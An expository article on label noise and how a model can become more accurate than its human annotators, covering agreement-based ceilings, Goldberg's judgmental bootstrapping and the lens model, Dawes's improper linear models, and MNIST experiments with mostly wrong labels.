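# When a model's predictions are more accurate than the human labels it learned from

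## What a label tells us, and two meanings of "ceiling"

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called a model, learns from examples that come with answers. A photograph of a retina might come with a disease grade, and a film review with the word "positive" or "negative". In many projects, people supply these answers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs resemble the answers. Developers then usually test the model against more answers from the same source.

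The people who label training data make mistakes and contradict one another. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that eye specialists grading the same retinal photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time. The paper argues that a model can still be more accurate than the people it learned from, provided that their errors are random. It describes the opposite view as the intuitive one. Training rewards the model only for imitating its teachers, so it is hard to see where extra accuracy would come from. The condition that the errors are random matters a great deal, and explaining why requires some vocabulary.

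### Labels, ground truth and reference standards

A label is the answer that a person or model attaches to an example to train or grade a system. An annotator is a person who supplies labels, whether a crowd worker or an expert. Ground truth is the correct answer itself, although researchers often use the term for their labels.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement, so a label, like an instrument reading, can be assessed for reliability (whether it would come out the same again) and validity (whether it is correct). They also note that if the ground truth were available to check every label against, nobody would need annotators.

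So researchers use a reference standard, the best available stand-in for ground truth, such as a panel's verdict or a later outcome. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes between comparing a new diagnostic test with a reference standard and comparing it with some other method, and the type of comparison determines which performance measures the manufacturer may report. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out, however, that when nobody can establish a disease with certainty, a study can only measure how well the test and the reference standard agree.

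Sometimes the substitute is inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots, discusses labels with a sensitivity of 0.27 against examination of the tissue itself, which means they identify 27 of every 100 diseased teeth. An AI system that agreed perfectly with these labels would miss the other 73. A paper reporting its perfect score could still satisfy the usual reporting guidelines, which call for a description of the reference standard but not for evidence that it is accurate.

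### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is random error, or noise, which means mistakes that vary from one occasion or annotator to the next. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of a fact-checker who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in another because of tiredness or distraction. If enough people label the claim, the correct labels will outnumber the mistaken ones.

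Systematic error, or bias, is a mistake that recurs in the same direction on the same kind of example. A fact-checker with no medical knowledge may always reject the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. Asking that person again won't correct the error, and asking other people helps only if they don't share the misconception.

Chew and colleagues put these distinctions into an equation borrowed from psychology and survey research. For annotator *i* labelling example *j* on occasion *t*,

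label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the truth about the example, βⱼ the error that its own difficulty or ambiguity induces, ρᵢ the annotator's stable tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ the noise of the moment. (For yes/no labels the sum sets the probability of a correct answer.) The equation is useful because different remedies remove different terms. Repeated labels from one person average away σ. Labels from many people average away ρ as well, so far as their tendencies point in different directions. Neither does anything about β, because a misleading example misleads everybody.

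Annotators can also disagree because their opinions or tastes differ, without anyone having made a mistake. One annotator finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another doesn't, and both stand by their answers when asked again. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that projects which try to eliminate such disagreement assume a single right answer that may not exist. In these cases there is no ground truth, so a model can't be more accurate than its annotators. It can only match somebody's view, and developers have to decide whose. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose that when users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, the labels should represent those users' preferences. Labels recording which of two chatbot replies a person prefers reflect both differences of opinion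 or taste and ordinary mistakes.

Counting disagreements is not enough to tell the kinds apart. Chew and colleagues used a dataset of 500 sentence pairs in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other and explained why. Two months later, the same four reviewed all the answers, including their own, without knowing who had given each one. Measured against the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. That figure is partly circular, since the researchers identified ambiguity from the pattern of the annotations. Comparing each annotator's answers with their own later verdicts is more informative. On ambiguous pairs, annotators were less likely to reject their original answers, because they had read the sentences differently and stood by their readings. Chew and colleagues conclude that the assumption of a single shared truth fits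 this dataset poorly, though they concede that two annotators who consistently side with each other may share a bad rule of thumb.

Asking the same person twice is the easiest way to check a label's reliability, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported whether annotators agreed with themselves.

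### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers instead report the agreement rate between annotators, because they can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. They can infer something about accuracy from this rate under certain assumptions.

Suppose two annotators answer a yes/no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1−*p*)², since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer to give. The agreement rate is therefore

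A = *p*² + (1−*p*)²

and solving for *p* gives *p* = (1 + √(2A−1)) / 2. An agreement rate of 73% implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 16%, so one also has to assume that the annotators beat a coin toss.)

With more than two possible answers, the formula changes because two people can both be wrong and still disagree. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a looser result for any number of answers, that the annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate. This is because annotators agree at least as often as they are both right, and the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies, provided that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. For 73% agreement, the bound is 85%, close to the exact figure for yes/no questions.

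Both results put an upper limit on how accurate annotators can be, given how often they agree. Neither guarantees that the annotators are accurate, and the exact result depends heavily on the assumption that they make errors independently. Two annotators who are each right on 84% of yes/no questions agree 100% of the time if they get the same questions wrong, but only 68% of the time if their errors never overlap.

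*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives a classroom example. Annotators who code pupils' engagement agree closely, but their labels miss quiet engagement, and an AI system that learns from those labels misses it too. In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue from cases in education that agreement should no longer be the test labelled data has to pass, and that researchers should check whether the labels predict anything, such as what pupils go on to learn.

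### The measurement ceiling

Faulty labels also distort the grading of models. Write η for the noise rate, the share of labels that are wrong, and *a* for a model's true accuracy on a yes/no question. The model matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong, so if their errors are independent its score is

score = *a*(1−η) + (1−*a*)η

A perfect model, with *a* = 1, scores 1−η. When 20% of the labels are wrong, it scores 80%. This is the measurement ceiling, and only better labels can raise an unbiased model's score above it. Wrong labels also make the differences between models look smaller. With the same 20% of labels wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, so the true gap of 20 points between it and the perfect model is measured as 12.

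Developers can estimate the ceiling by rechecking a sample of labels. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn, a listener rechecked 197 clips. The labels were 99.3% accurate where two recorded sources of evidence agreed and 93.5% accurate elsewhere, or 97.1% accurate overall. A score much above that would mean that a model was reproducing labelling errors. The best model scored 86%, so the ceiling was not yet limiting it. The listener also made mistakes on three clips, where all seven of the project's labellers disagreed with the listener and a second hearing showed that the labellers were right.

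Ratings on a scale have a similar limit. A model's correlation with people's average ratings can be no higher than the square root of those ratings' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people on foot, reports a limit of 0.74 and a model correlation of 0.26. Noisy ratings explain part of the gap between the model's correlation and a perfect one, and the model's own weakness explains much of the rest.

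For years many researchers mistook the rate at which annotators agree with each other for the ceiling. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers on language processing that state this as a fact without citing a source. Neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one. They found 20 systems that had exceeded the supposed limit. The arithmetic for yes/no questions with independent errors shows why systems can exceed it.

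| Share of labels wrong (η) | How often two annotators agree | What a perfect model scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 16% | 73% | 84% |
| 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 30% | 58% | 70% |

When two annotators disagree, either may have made a mistake, but when a perfect model disagrees with an annotator, the annotator must be wrong. The middle column also gives the score of a model exactly as accurate as the annotators. On these assumptions, a model that matches the labels more often than annotators match each other is therefore more accurate than they are.

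Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, reproduced the effect in simulations. Two artificial annotators labelled examples with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the annotators scored 0.58 against each other and the model averaged 0.67 against them. The model lost this advantage when it lacked a piece of information that the annotators relied on heavily.

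All of this assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors, which is a doubtful assumption for a model that learned from the same annotators. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives a more general formula, with an added term for how the model's accuracy varies with the noise from example to example. If the model tends to be wrong where the labels are wrong, its score is higher than the simple formula predicts. In the extreme case, the annotators share a misconception about a fixed 20% of examples and the model learns it exactly. That model is right 80% of the time but scores 100% against their labels, while a perfect model scores 80%.

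The same difficulty limits what Xu and colleagues can establish. They show that a model's score against combined human labels understates its true accuracy, provided that when the label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, they put average human accuracy at no more than 88% (90% on a more cautious version of the bound). The best model they considered scored 92%, and they concluded with over 99.9% confidence that it beat the average annotator. But the condition fails when the model has faithfully learned the annotators' misconception. Xu and colleagues could confirm the condition only on toy tasks with known answers, such as picking out the most common colour in an image, and they advise users of their method to collect a small set of known-correct answers first.

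### The learning ceiling

The learning ceiling is the separate idea that a model cannot become more accurate than the labels it trained on. The measurement ceiling concerns the labels used for grading. People confuse the two because the same annotators usually supply both sets of labels, so a model that has become more accurate than the annotators still appears less accurate than they are. Testing whether a model is more accurate than its training labels requires a reference standard better than those labels.

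A simple example gives reason to doubt the learning ceiling. Suppose 1,000 examples are so alike that a model has to give them all the same answer, and 80% of their labels are right. The model fits the labels best by giving the majority answer, which makes it right on all 1,000 even though 200 of the labels were wrong. Averaging over similar examples has the same effect here as averaging over annotators. But if the annotators share a mistake about this kind of example, the majority answer is wrong, and the model gets all 1,000 wrong.

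*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) analyses a favourable case, in which an ideal classifier learns from labels that are wrong uniformly at random, with every wrong answer equally likely. The classifier's score on equally noisy test labels falls as the noise grows, but its accuracy on correct labels holds up until a tipping point. For a task with 1,000 categories, that point comes only when more than 99.9% of the training labels are wrong. Human errors are not uniform, because annotators confuse similar categories and share misconceptions. We therefore can't use a theorem about uniform noise to determine how many of these errors a model will learn.

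## Clinical psychologists and linear models of their own judgments

Psychologists were comparing people with models of those people decades before neural networks were widely used. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who interviews callers by telephone and estimates how likely each one is to attempt suicide. If the staff knew what had happened to past callers, a statistician could fit a formula to those outcomes, and studies since the 1950s had found that such formulas usually predict at least as well as clinicians. But the staff only occasionally learn the outcomes, so the psychologist's estimates are the only plentiful labels. Goldberg asked whether a formula fitted to those estimates could be more accurate than the psychologist who made them.

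Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping (statisticians use "bootstrap" for something unrelated). *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) defines it as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. A linear regression gives each piece of information a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the forecasts.

### Goldberg's experiment

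Goldberg tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. Clinic staff had diagnosed roughly half the patients as psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, and the others as neurotic, an older term for conditions such as chronic anxiety. Goldberg used these diagnoses as the reference standard.

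Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the scores meant little individually and that the skill lay in recognising patterns among them. If they were right, a formula that only adds up weighted scores should do badly.

Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each psychologist's ratings, with the 11 scores as inputs. He did not use the clinics' diagnoses to fit these models. He then calculated the validity of the ratings and the models, meaning their correlation with the diagnoses. A validity of 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the diagnoses, and 1 means they match perfectly.

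| | Validity of the ratings | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 | .31 |
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 | .33 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The largest gain was .07, and no psychologist beat their own model by more than .01.

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "lacks the machine's reliability". Boredom, tiredness and distraction make the same psychologist rate the same profile differently on different days. These lapses are unrelated to the 11 scores, so over hundreds of profiles their effects on each weight roughly cancel out. The fitted weights reflect the psychologist's usual practice, and the model applies them identically to every patient.

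A model would save a psychologist work only if it succeeded on profiles that the psychologist had not yet rated. Goldberg therefore fitted each model to its psychologist's ratings of some of the profiles and compared their accuracy on the others. When he used half the profiles for fitting, the model was more accurate in 86% of the comparisons. This fell to 79% when he used a seventh of the profiles (123) and 72% when he used a tenth (86).

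The gain is real but small. The typical psychologist's judgments account for about 8% of the variation in the diagnoses (the square of their validity), and the typical model's predictions account for just under 10%. An actuarial formula, meaning one designed to predict the diagnoses themselves, did much better. It adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two others, and its validity of .44 is higher than that of any of the psychologists or their models. The best possible linear weights for these patients reach .46. Bootstrapping is therefore a substitute for such a formula when outcomes are missing, as Goldberg intended.

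### The lens model equation

Goldberg also worked out when a model of a judge should be more accurate than the judge. He used an equation from the lens model, a theory of judgment based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who described people as seeing an uncertain outcome through a "lens" of imperfect clues.

A regression splits a psychologist's ratings into a weighted sum of the scores and a remainder that no weighted sum can reproduce. A second regression, fitted to the diagnoses, splits those in the same way. The remainders from a regression are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of its inputs. This leaves only two ways for the ratings to correlate with the diagnoses: the two weighted sums can correlate, or the two remainders can. Writing rₐ for the psychologist's validity,

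rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

The first product is the contribution of the weighted sums, and the second is the contribution of the remainders.

| Term | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Correlation between the psychologist's weighted sum and the best one | .68 | .72 |
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses | .46 | .46 |
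| Rₛ | How closely the ratings follow the psychologist's own weighted sum | .77 | .89 |
| C | Correlation between the two remainders | .08 | .13 |

A positive C means that when psychologists depart from their usual weights, they are partly responding to something real that the best linear formula misses. Researchers usually call Rₛ consistency, but the name is slightly misleading because a psychologist who always followed the same nonlinear rule would be perfectly consistent and still have an Rₛ below 1.

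Now replace the psychologist with the model. Its predictions are a weighted sum with no remainder, so Rₛ becomes 1 and the second product disappears. The model's validity is

rₘ = G·Rₑ

Subtracting the psychologist's validity from this shows that the model wins when

G·Rₑ·(1−Rₛ) > C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

The left side is what psychologists lose by applying their own weights inconsistently, and the right side is what they gain from knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, the loss is .68 × .46 × .23, or about .07, and the gain is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .05. The model's small advantage is the difference between these two larger amounts.

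The equation also shows which errors the model keeps. With the best weights, G would be 1 and the model's validity would be .46 instead of .31. The .15 difference comes from giving some scores too much weight and others too little on every profile, a systematic error that the regression copies. In terms of the equation that Chew and colleagues use for labelling errors, bootstrapping removes momentary noise (σ) and preserves the annotator's stable tendencies (ρ). Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning to this effect by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser.

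### Why modelling the average does not help

When Goldberg averaged the 29 ratings of each profile, the validity rose to .35, but fitting a model to these averages lowered it to .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the psychologists' momentary lapses, as the rise in Rₛ from .77 to .89 shows, so a regression had little noise left to remove. Meanwhile C had risen from .08 to .13, because averaging removes less of the nonlinear knowledge that psychologists share than of their lapses. With these values, inconsistency lowers the average rating's validity by about .04 and nonlinear knowledge raises it by about .05. The model removes both, so it now loses slightly more validity than it gains.

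Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments also worked better than modelling one psychologist (.35 against .31), since averaging can cancel some of their stable tendencies too. But G rose only from .68 to .72. If the psychologists had misjudged the weights in unrelated ways, averaging should have brought G much closer to 1, so most of their weighting errors must have been shared.

The drawback of averaging is that every psychologist has to rate every new patient. When clinicians' time is scarce, Goldberg suggests modelling the average instead, which requires them to rate only one batch of profiles. The model's validity of .33 is still better than the typical psychologist's .28. Modelling the right psychologist would raise validity to .43, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify that person without diagnoses. Consistency (Rₛ) didn't help, because it was unrelated to accuracy.

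### Knowledge that a weighted sum leaves out

The psychologists' positive C means that a linear model leaves out something useful. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, identified part of it using the same 861 profiles. The psychologists had considered how widely a patient's scores varied within the scales associated with psychosis and within those associated with neurosis. This made sense because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a clinic to diagnose psychosis. A patient with one very high and one low score was therefore more likely to be psychotic than a patient with two middling scores and the same total.

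Ganzach added two measures of spread to a linear formula fitted to diagnoses. When he fitted the formula to a second group and tested it on the 861 patients, the addition raised its validity from .44 to .46. When he reversed the groups, validity rose from .41 to .45. Psychologists whose ratings depended more on the spread of the psychotic scores also tended to have a higher C. A purely linear model misses this part of the psychologists' skill, but a regression that included the spread as an input could have learned it from their ratings.

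Ganzach also describes a weakness in the reference standard. The clinic staff could see the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the 861 patients, and only 300 patients were certainly diagnosed without them. Agreement between the diagnoses and any prediction based on the MMPI may therefore partly reflect how the staff read the test.

Goldberg's results for those 300 patients, who were in three sets, are less favourable to the models. The typical model beat the typical psychologist in the two smaller sets, with 77 and 42 patients, but lost .13 to .20 in the largest, with 181. That was the psychologists' only clear win in any of the seven sets, and their C was also highest there, at .19. These patients alone would be weak evidence that models beat their judges.

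### Random weights

Goldberg thought that a regression fitted to a psychologist's judgments captures the psychologist's expertise and removes the noise. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), objected that predicting more accurately than the psychologist is not enough to show this, because any formula is perfectly consistent. To show that the psychologist's weights matter, one has to compare them with weights from another source.

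Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights are chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper if they come from any other source, such as a judge's ratings. To build improper models, he and Bernard Corrigan put the inputs on a common scale and decided whether each should raise or lower the prediction. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each of five prediction tasks.

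| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
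| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

The models beat the judges on all five tasks, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better than the models every time. The judges' particular weights therefore contributed very little to the models' accuracy. As long as each input is weighted in the right direction, most sets of weights rank people in much the same order. For example, if x and y are unrelated, x + 2y and 2x + y still have a correlation of .80.

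This narrows the claim for bootstrapping, but the model still depends on people to know which facts are relevant and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and recording information and bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded several features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

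Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. Robert Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg reanalysed the data and found that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which linear models handle poorly. After he rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models were more accurate than the loan officers they modelled. As with the spread of the MMPI scores, the result depended on whether the model could represent how the experts made their judgments.

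### Hiring decisions for 847 managers

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the random-weights test on real hiring assessments. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, in three samples. The assessments included interviews, group discussions and tests, and produced ratings on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication. The psychologists combined these ratings into an overall rating of how well each candidate fitted the job. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall ratings with supervisors' ratings of job performance.

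They also combined the seven ratings with 10,000 random formulas, each of which applied one set of random positive weights to every candidate in a sample. The experts' correlations with job performance in the three samples were .17, .16 and .13, while the random formulas averaged .18, .34 and .24. The experts were beaten by 76.8% of the random formulas in the first sample and by all of them in the other two.

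Yu and Kuncel then removed the consistency by drawing new random weights for every candidate. The average correlations fell to .09, .16 and .12, clearly below the experts' correlations in the first sample and about level with them in the others. Both simulations used the same ratings and the same range of weights, so the difference between their results measures the effect of consistency alone. Adding up the seven ratings worked about as well as keeping one random set of weights, with correlations of .19, .33 and .22. Adding is also safer, because nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular random set will predict well.

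These experts were inconsistent as a group, which differs slightly from what Goldberg measured. Each had assessed only about 8 to 14 candidates on average, too few to analyze separately, so Yu and Kuncel pooled their ratings. If one assessor was more generous than another, or cared more about leadership, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each assessor had applied a fixed rule. A formula removes both the differences between assessors and the inconsistency within each one, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

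The assessors predicted less accurately than the formula even though they may well have had information it lacked, since some of them had probably met the candidates and read their CVs. The usual defence of experts is that they can use such information to correct the formula. Meehl called the decisive facts broken-leg cues. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Yu and Kuncel suggest that such facts are rare by definition, and that people think they see them more often than they do. An expert who overrules the formula for every apparent exception can lose more accuracy on the false ones than they gain on the real ones.

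*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It included only comparisons in which the formula used no information that the expert lacked. The formulas still predicted job performance more than 50% better than the experts' overall judgments did. However, many of the formulas had weights fitted to outcomes, so the figure measures the accuracy lost by combining information intuitively, not the benefit of modelling a particular judge.

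### How large the gain is across studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens-model results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks. The judges' average validity was .55, and that of the models of them was .64. The model validities were calculated as G·Rₑ rather than tested on new cases, so they may be somewhat too high. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many of which gave judges no opportunity to use nonlinear knowledge. The models' average gain over the judges was .10 in the laboratory and .06 in the field.

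Expertise made a larger difference. Models of novices gained .11 over the novices, while models of experts gained only .01 over the experts. The experts were still erratic enough to meet Goldberg's condition, with an average Rₛ of .83 against .79 for novices. But their C averaged .17, compared with .03 for novices, so a linear model of an expert loses nearly as much accuracy as it gains. The gain was also smaller when judges had to find or interpret the clues (.05) than when researchers supplied them as numbers (.10).

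Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback and could learn from it, because people seldom get feedback in real life. That left 52 tasks and 1,110 models. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of .07. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a slightly smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar flaws, the average gain rose to .23 and experts gained more than novices. The corrected figures estimate what would happen with perfect measurements. The uncorrected figures are the better guide for someone deciding whether to replace an expert with a model, because that person has to use the measurements actually available.

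Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions", and that people could therefore apply it blindly where outcomes are unknown. This conclusion holds better for averages than for individual judges. Kaufmann (2010), in *The Psychometric Beauty of Expert Models*, examined 95 individual judges in medical studies. A linear model was the best choice for 47 of them and a nonlinear model for seven, but for the other 41 no model improved on the judge. Without outcome data, a hospital that replaced one of these judges with a model could not know which group the judge was in.

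## Handwritten digits with mostly wrong labels

Goldberg had to judge his models against clinic diagnoses of doubtful accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with correct labels and adding errors on purpose, so they know both the right answers and what kind of errors the labels contain. Guan and colleagues did this in a short demonstration at the start of their paper, which is mostly about photographs of the retina.

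The researchers used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. They trained a small neural network, a model made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, on 50,000 of the images and used another 10,000 to tune its settings. Before training, they changed a chosen share of the labels to one of the other nine digits at random. They did this only once per experiment, so each image had the same label every time the network saw it. The network therefore couldn't average many labels for the same image and could only benefit from combining different images.

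They then tested the network on 10,000 new images with correct labels.

| Training labels that were wrong | Network's error rate on new images |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

In the last case, 20% of the labels were correct, and the network trained on them classified almost 92% of digits correctly. Its error rate rose steeply only when even fewer of the labels were correct.

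### Why mostly wrong labels can be enough

If 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, then among 1,000 similar-looking sevens, about 200 are labeled 7 and about 89 are labeled with each of the other digits. A network that gives all of these images the same answer fits the labels best by answering 7. The right label only has to be more common than any other label, even if most of the labels are wrong.

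The correct label's lead over each wrong label shrinks as the noise rate rises, and disappears at 90%, when all ten digits are equally common. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show in *Label Noise* that with K possible answers and evenly spread errors, the lead disappears at a noise rate of (K−1)/K, which is 50% for two answers and 90% for ten. When they trained a network on MNIST at different noise rates, its accuracy stayed close to the best achievable level until the noise approached 90%, then collapsed.

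Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) came very close to this threshold in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. For every correctly labelled digit, they added 100 with random labels. Some random labels are right by luck, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all of them had been random. A four-layer network still reached 91% accuracy. Most of the added examples were repeats of the same images with new labels. Results were almost identical with fresh images, so the repetition doesn't seem to have made the task easier than Guan's.

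The wrong labels don't have to be spread evenly across the digits. In another test, Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made the wrong labels more likely to be digits that networks often confuse with the right one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

### The cost of random errors in data

The theory is simplest for yes/no questions. Write p(x) for the probability that the right answer is yes for examples that look like x, and suppose that each label is wrong with probability η, whatever the example. A "yes" label can arise in two ways. Either the right answer is yes and the label is correct, or the right answer is no and the label is wrong. The probability of a "yes" label is therefore

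q(x) = (1−η)p(x) + η(1−p(x)) = η + (1−2η)p(x)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q(x) − ½ = (1−2η)(p(x) − ½)

When η is below one half, the multiplier 1−2η is positive, so "yes" is the more common label exactly where yes is the more probable answer. A model that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would therefore choose the same answers as one that learned from correct labels. At η = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ the more common label is the less probable answer.

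The multiplier also shows how much harm the noise does. Suppose 60% of scans of a certain kind show a disease, so the best single answer for them is "yes". Among 100 correct labels, we expect 60 to be "yes", typically give or take about 5 by chance. That is 10 more than an even split, or twice the typical variation.

If η = 0.4, the probability of a "yes" label becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Among 100 labels we expect only 52 to be "yes", and the count still varies by about 5, so "no" is the majority in almost a third of such samples. With 2,500 labels, we expect 1,300 to be "yes", which is 50 more than an even split, and the count typically varies by about 25. It therefore takes 25 times as many labels to make the lead twice the variation again.

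In general, random errors multiply the lead by 1−2η, and making up for this takes about 1/(1−2η)² times as many labels. That factor is only 1.6 at η = 0.1, but it is 100 at η = 0.45. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a simple linear classifier with d inputs. The number of labels the classifier needs to become more accurate than those labels is roughly proportional to d/(1−2η)², and no other method can improve on this dependence on d and η.

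The digit experiments follow a similar rule. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick's network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The right digit's lead over each wrong digit shrank by a factor of 4.6, and the square of 4.6 is about 21, close to the increase in labels.

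Guan and colleagues estimated the cost in another way, using mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces our uncertainty about the right answer. Before we see a label, ten equally likely digits leave an uncertainty of ln 10, or about 2.303 units. A correct label removes all of it. After a label that is right only 20% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.8 ln(0.8/9) ≈ 0.322 + 1.936 = 2.258

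Such a label therefore removes only about 0.044 units, about a fiftieth of what a correct label removes. On this estimate, 60,000 of them are equivalent to 60,000 × 0.044 / 2.3, or about 1,150 correct labels. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels produced similar results. About 12,000 of the 60,000 labels are correct, but they are far less useful than a set of 12,000 with no wrong labels mixed in, because nobody knows which ones they are. By the same calculation, 60,000 labels at 50% noise are equivalent to about 13,300 correct ones.

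### Memorisation and early stopping

All this assumes that the network gives similar images similar answers. A large network can instead fit each wrong label individually. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained a nine-layer network on MNIST with half the labels wrong, going through the training images 200 times. It ended with an accuracy of 66% on new images, whereas Guan's much smaller network had reached almost 98% at the same noise rate. (The two experiments differed in more than the size of the network, since Guan and colleagues tuned theirs and reported the best one.)

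Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (2026), a study of software that locates infants' limbs in images, still treats this as well established. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that it happens because each training step combines the weight adjustments from a batch of examples. The adjustments from random wrong labels conflict and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels reinforce one another. Once the network has learned the general pattern, most of the labels it still fails to match are wrong, and further training fits them one by one.

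Developers can therefore use early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving. This works even with noisy held-out labels if their errors are random, because the network's score against them rises and falls with its true accuracy, so both peak at about the same time.

In Rolnick's experiments, larger networks tolerated label noise better. But Das and colleagues found that a deeper network did worse than a shallower one on a task with 100 categories and noisy labels, with 37.5% accuracy compared with 44.5%. Part of the difference may be that Rolnick's training sets repeated each image with many contradictory labels, which no network can memorise.

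Many methods try to prevent memorisation without stopping training early. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) divides most of them into those that select or reweight training examples and those that correct the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

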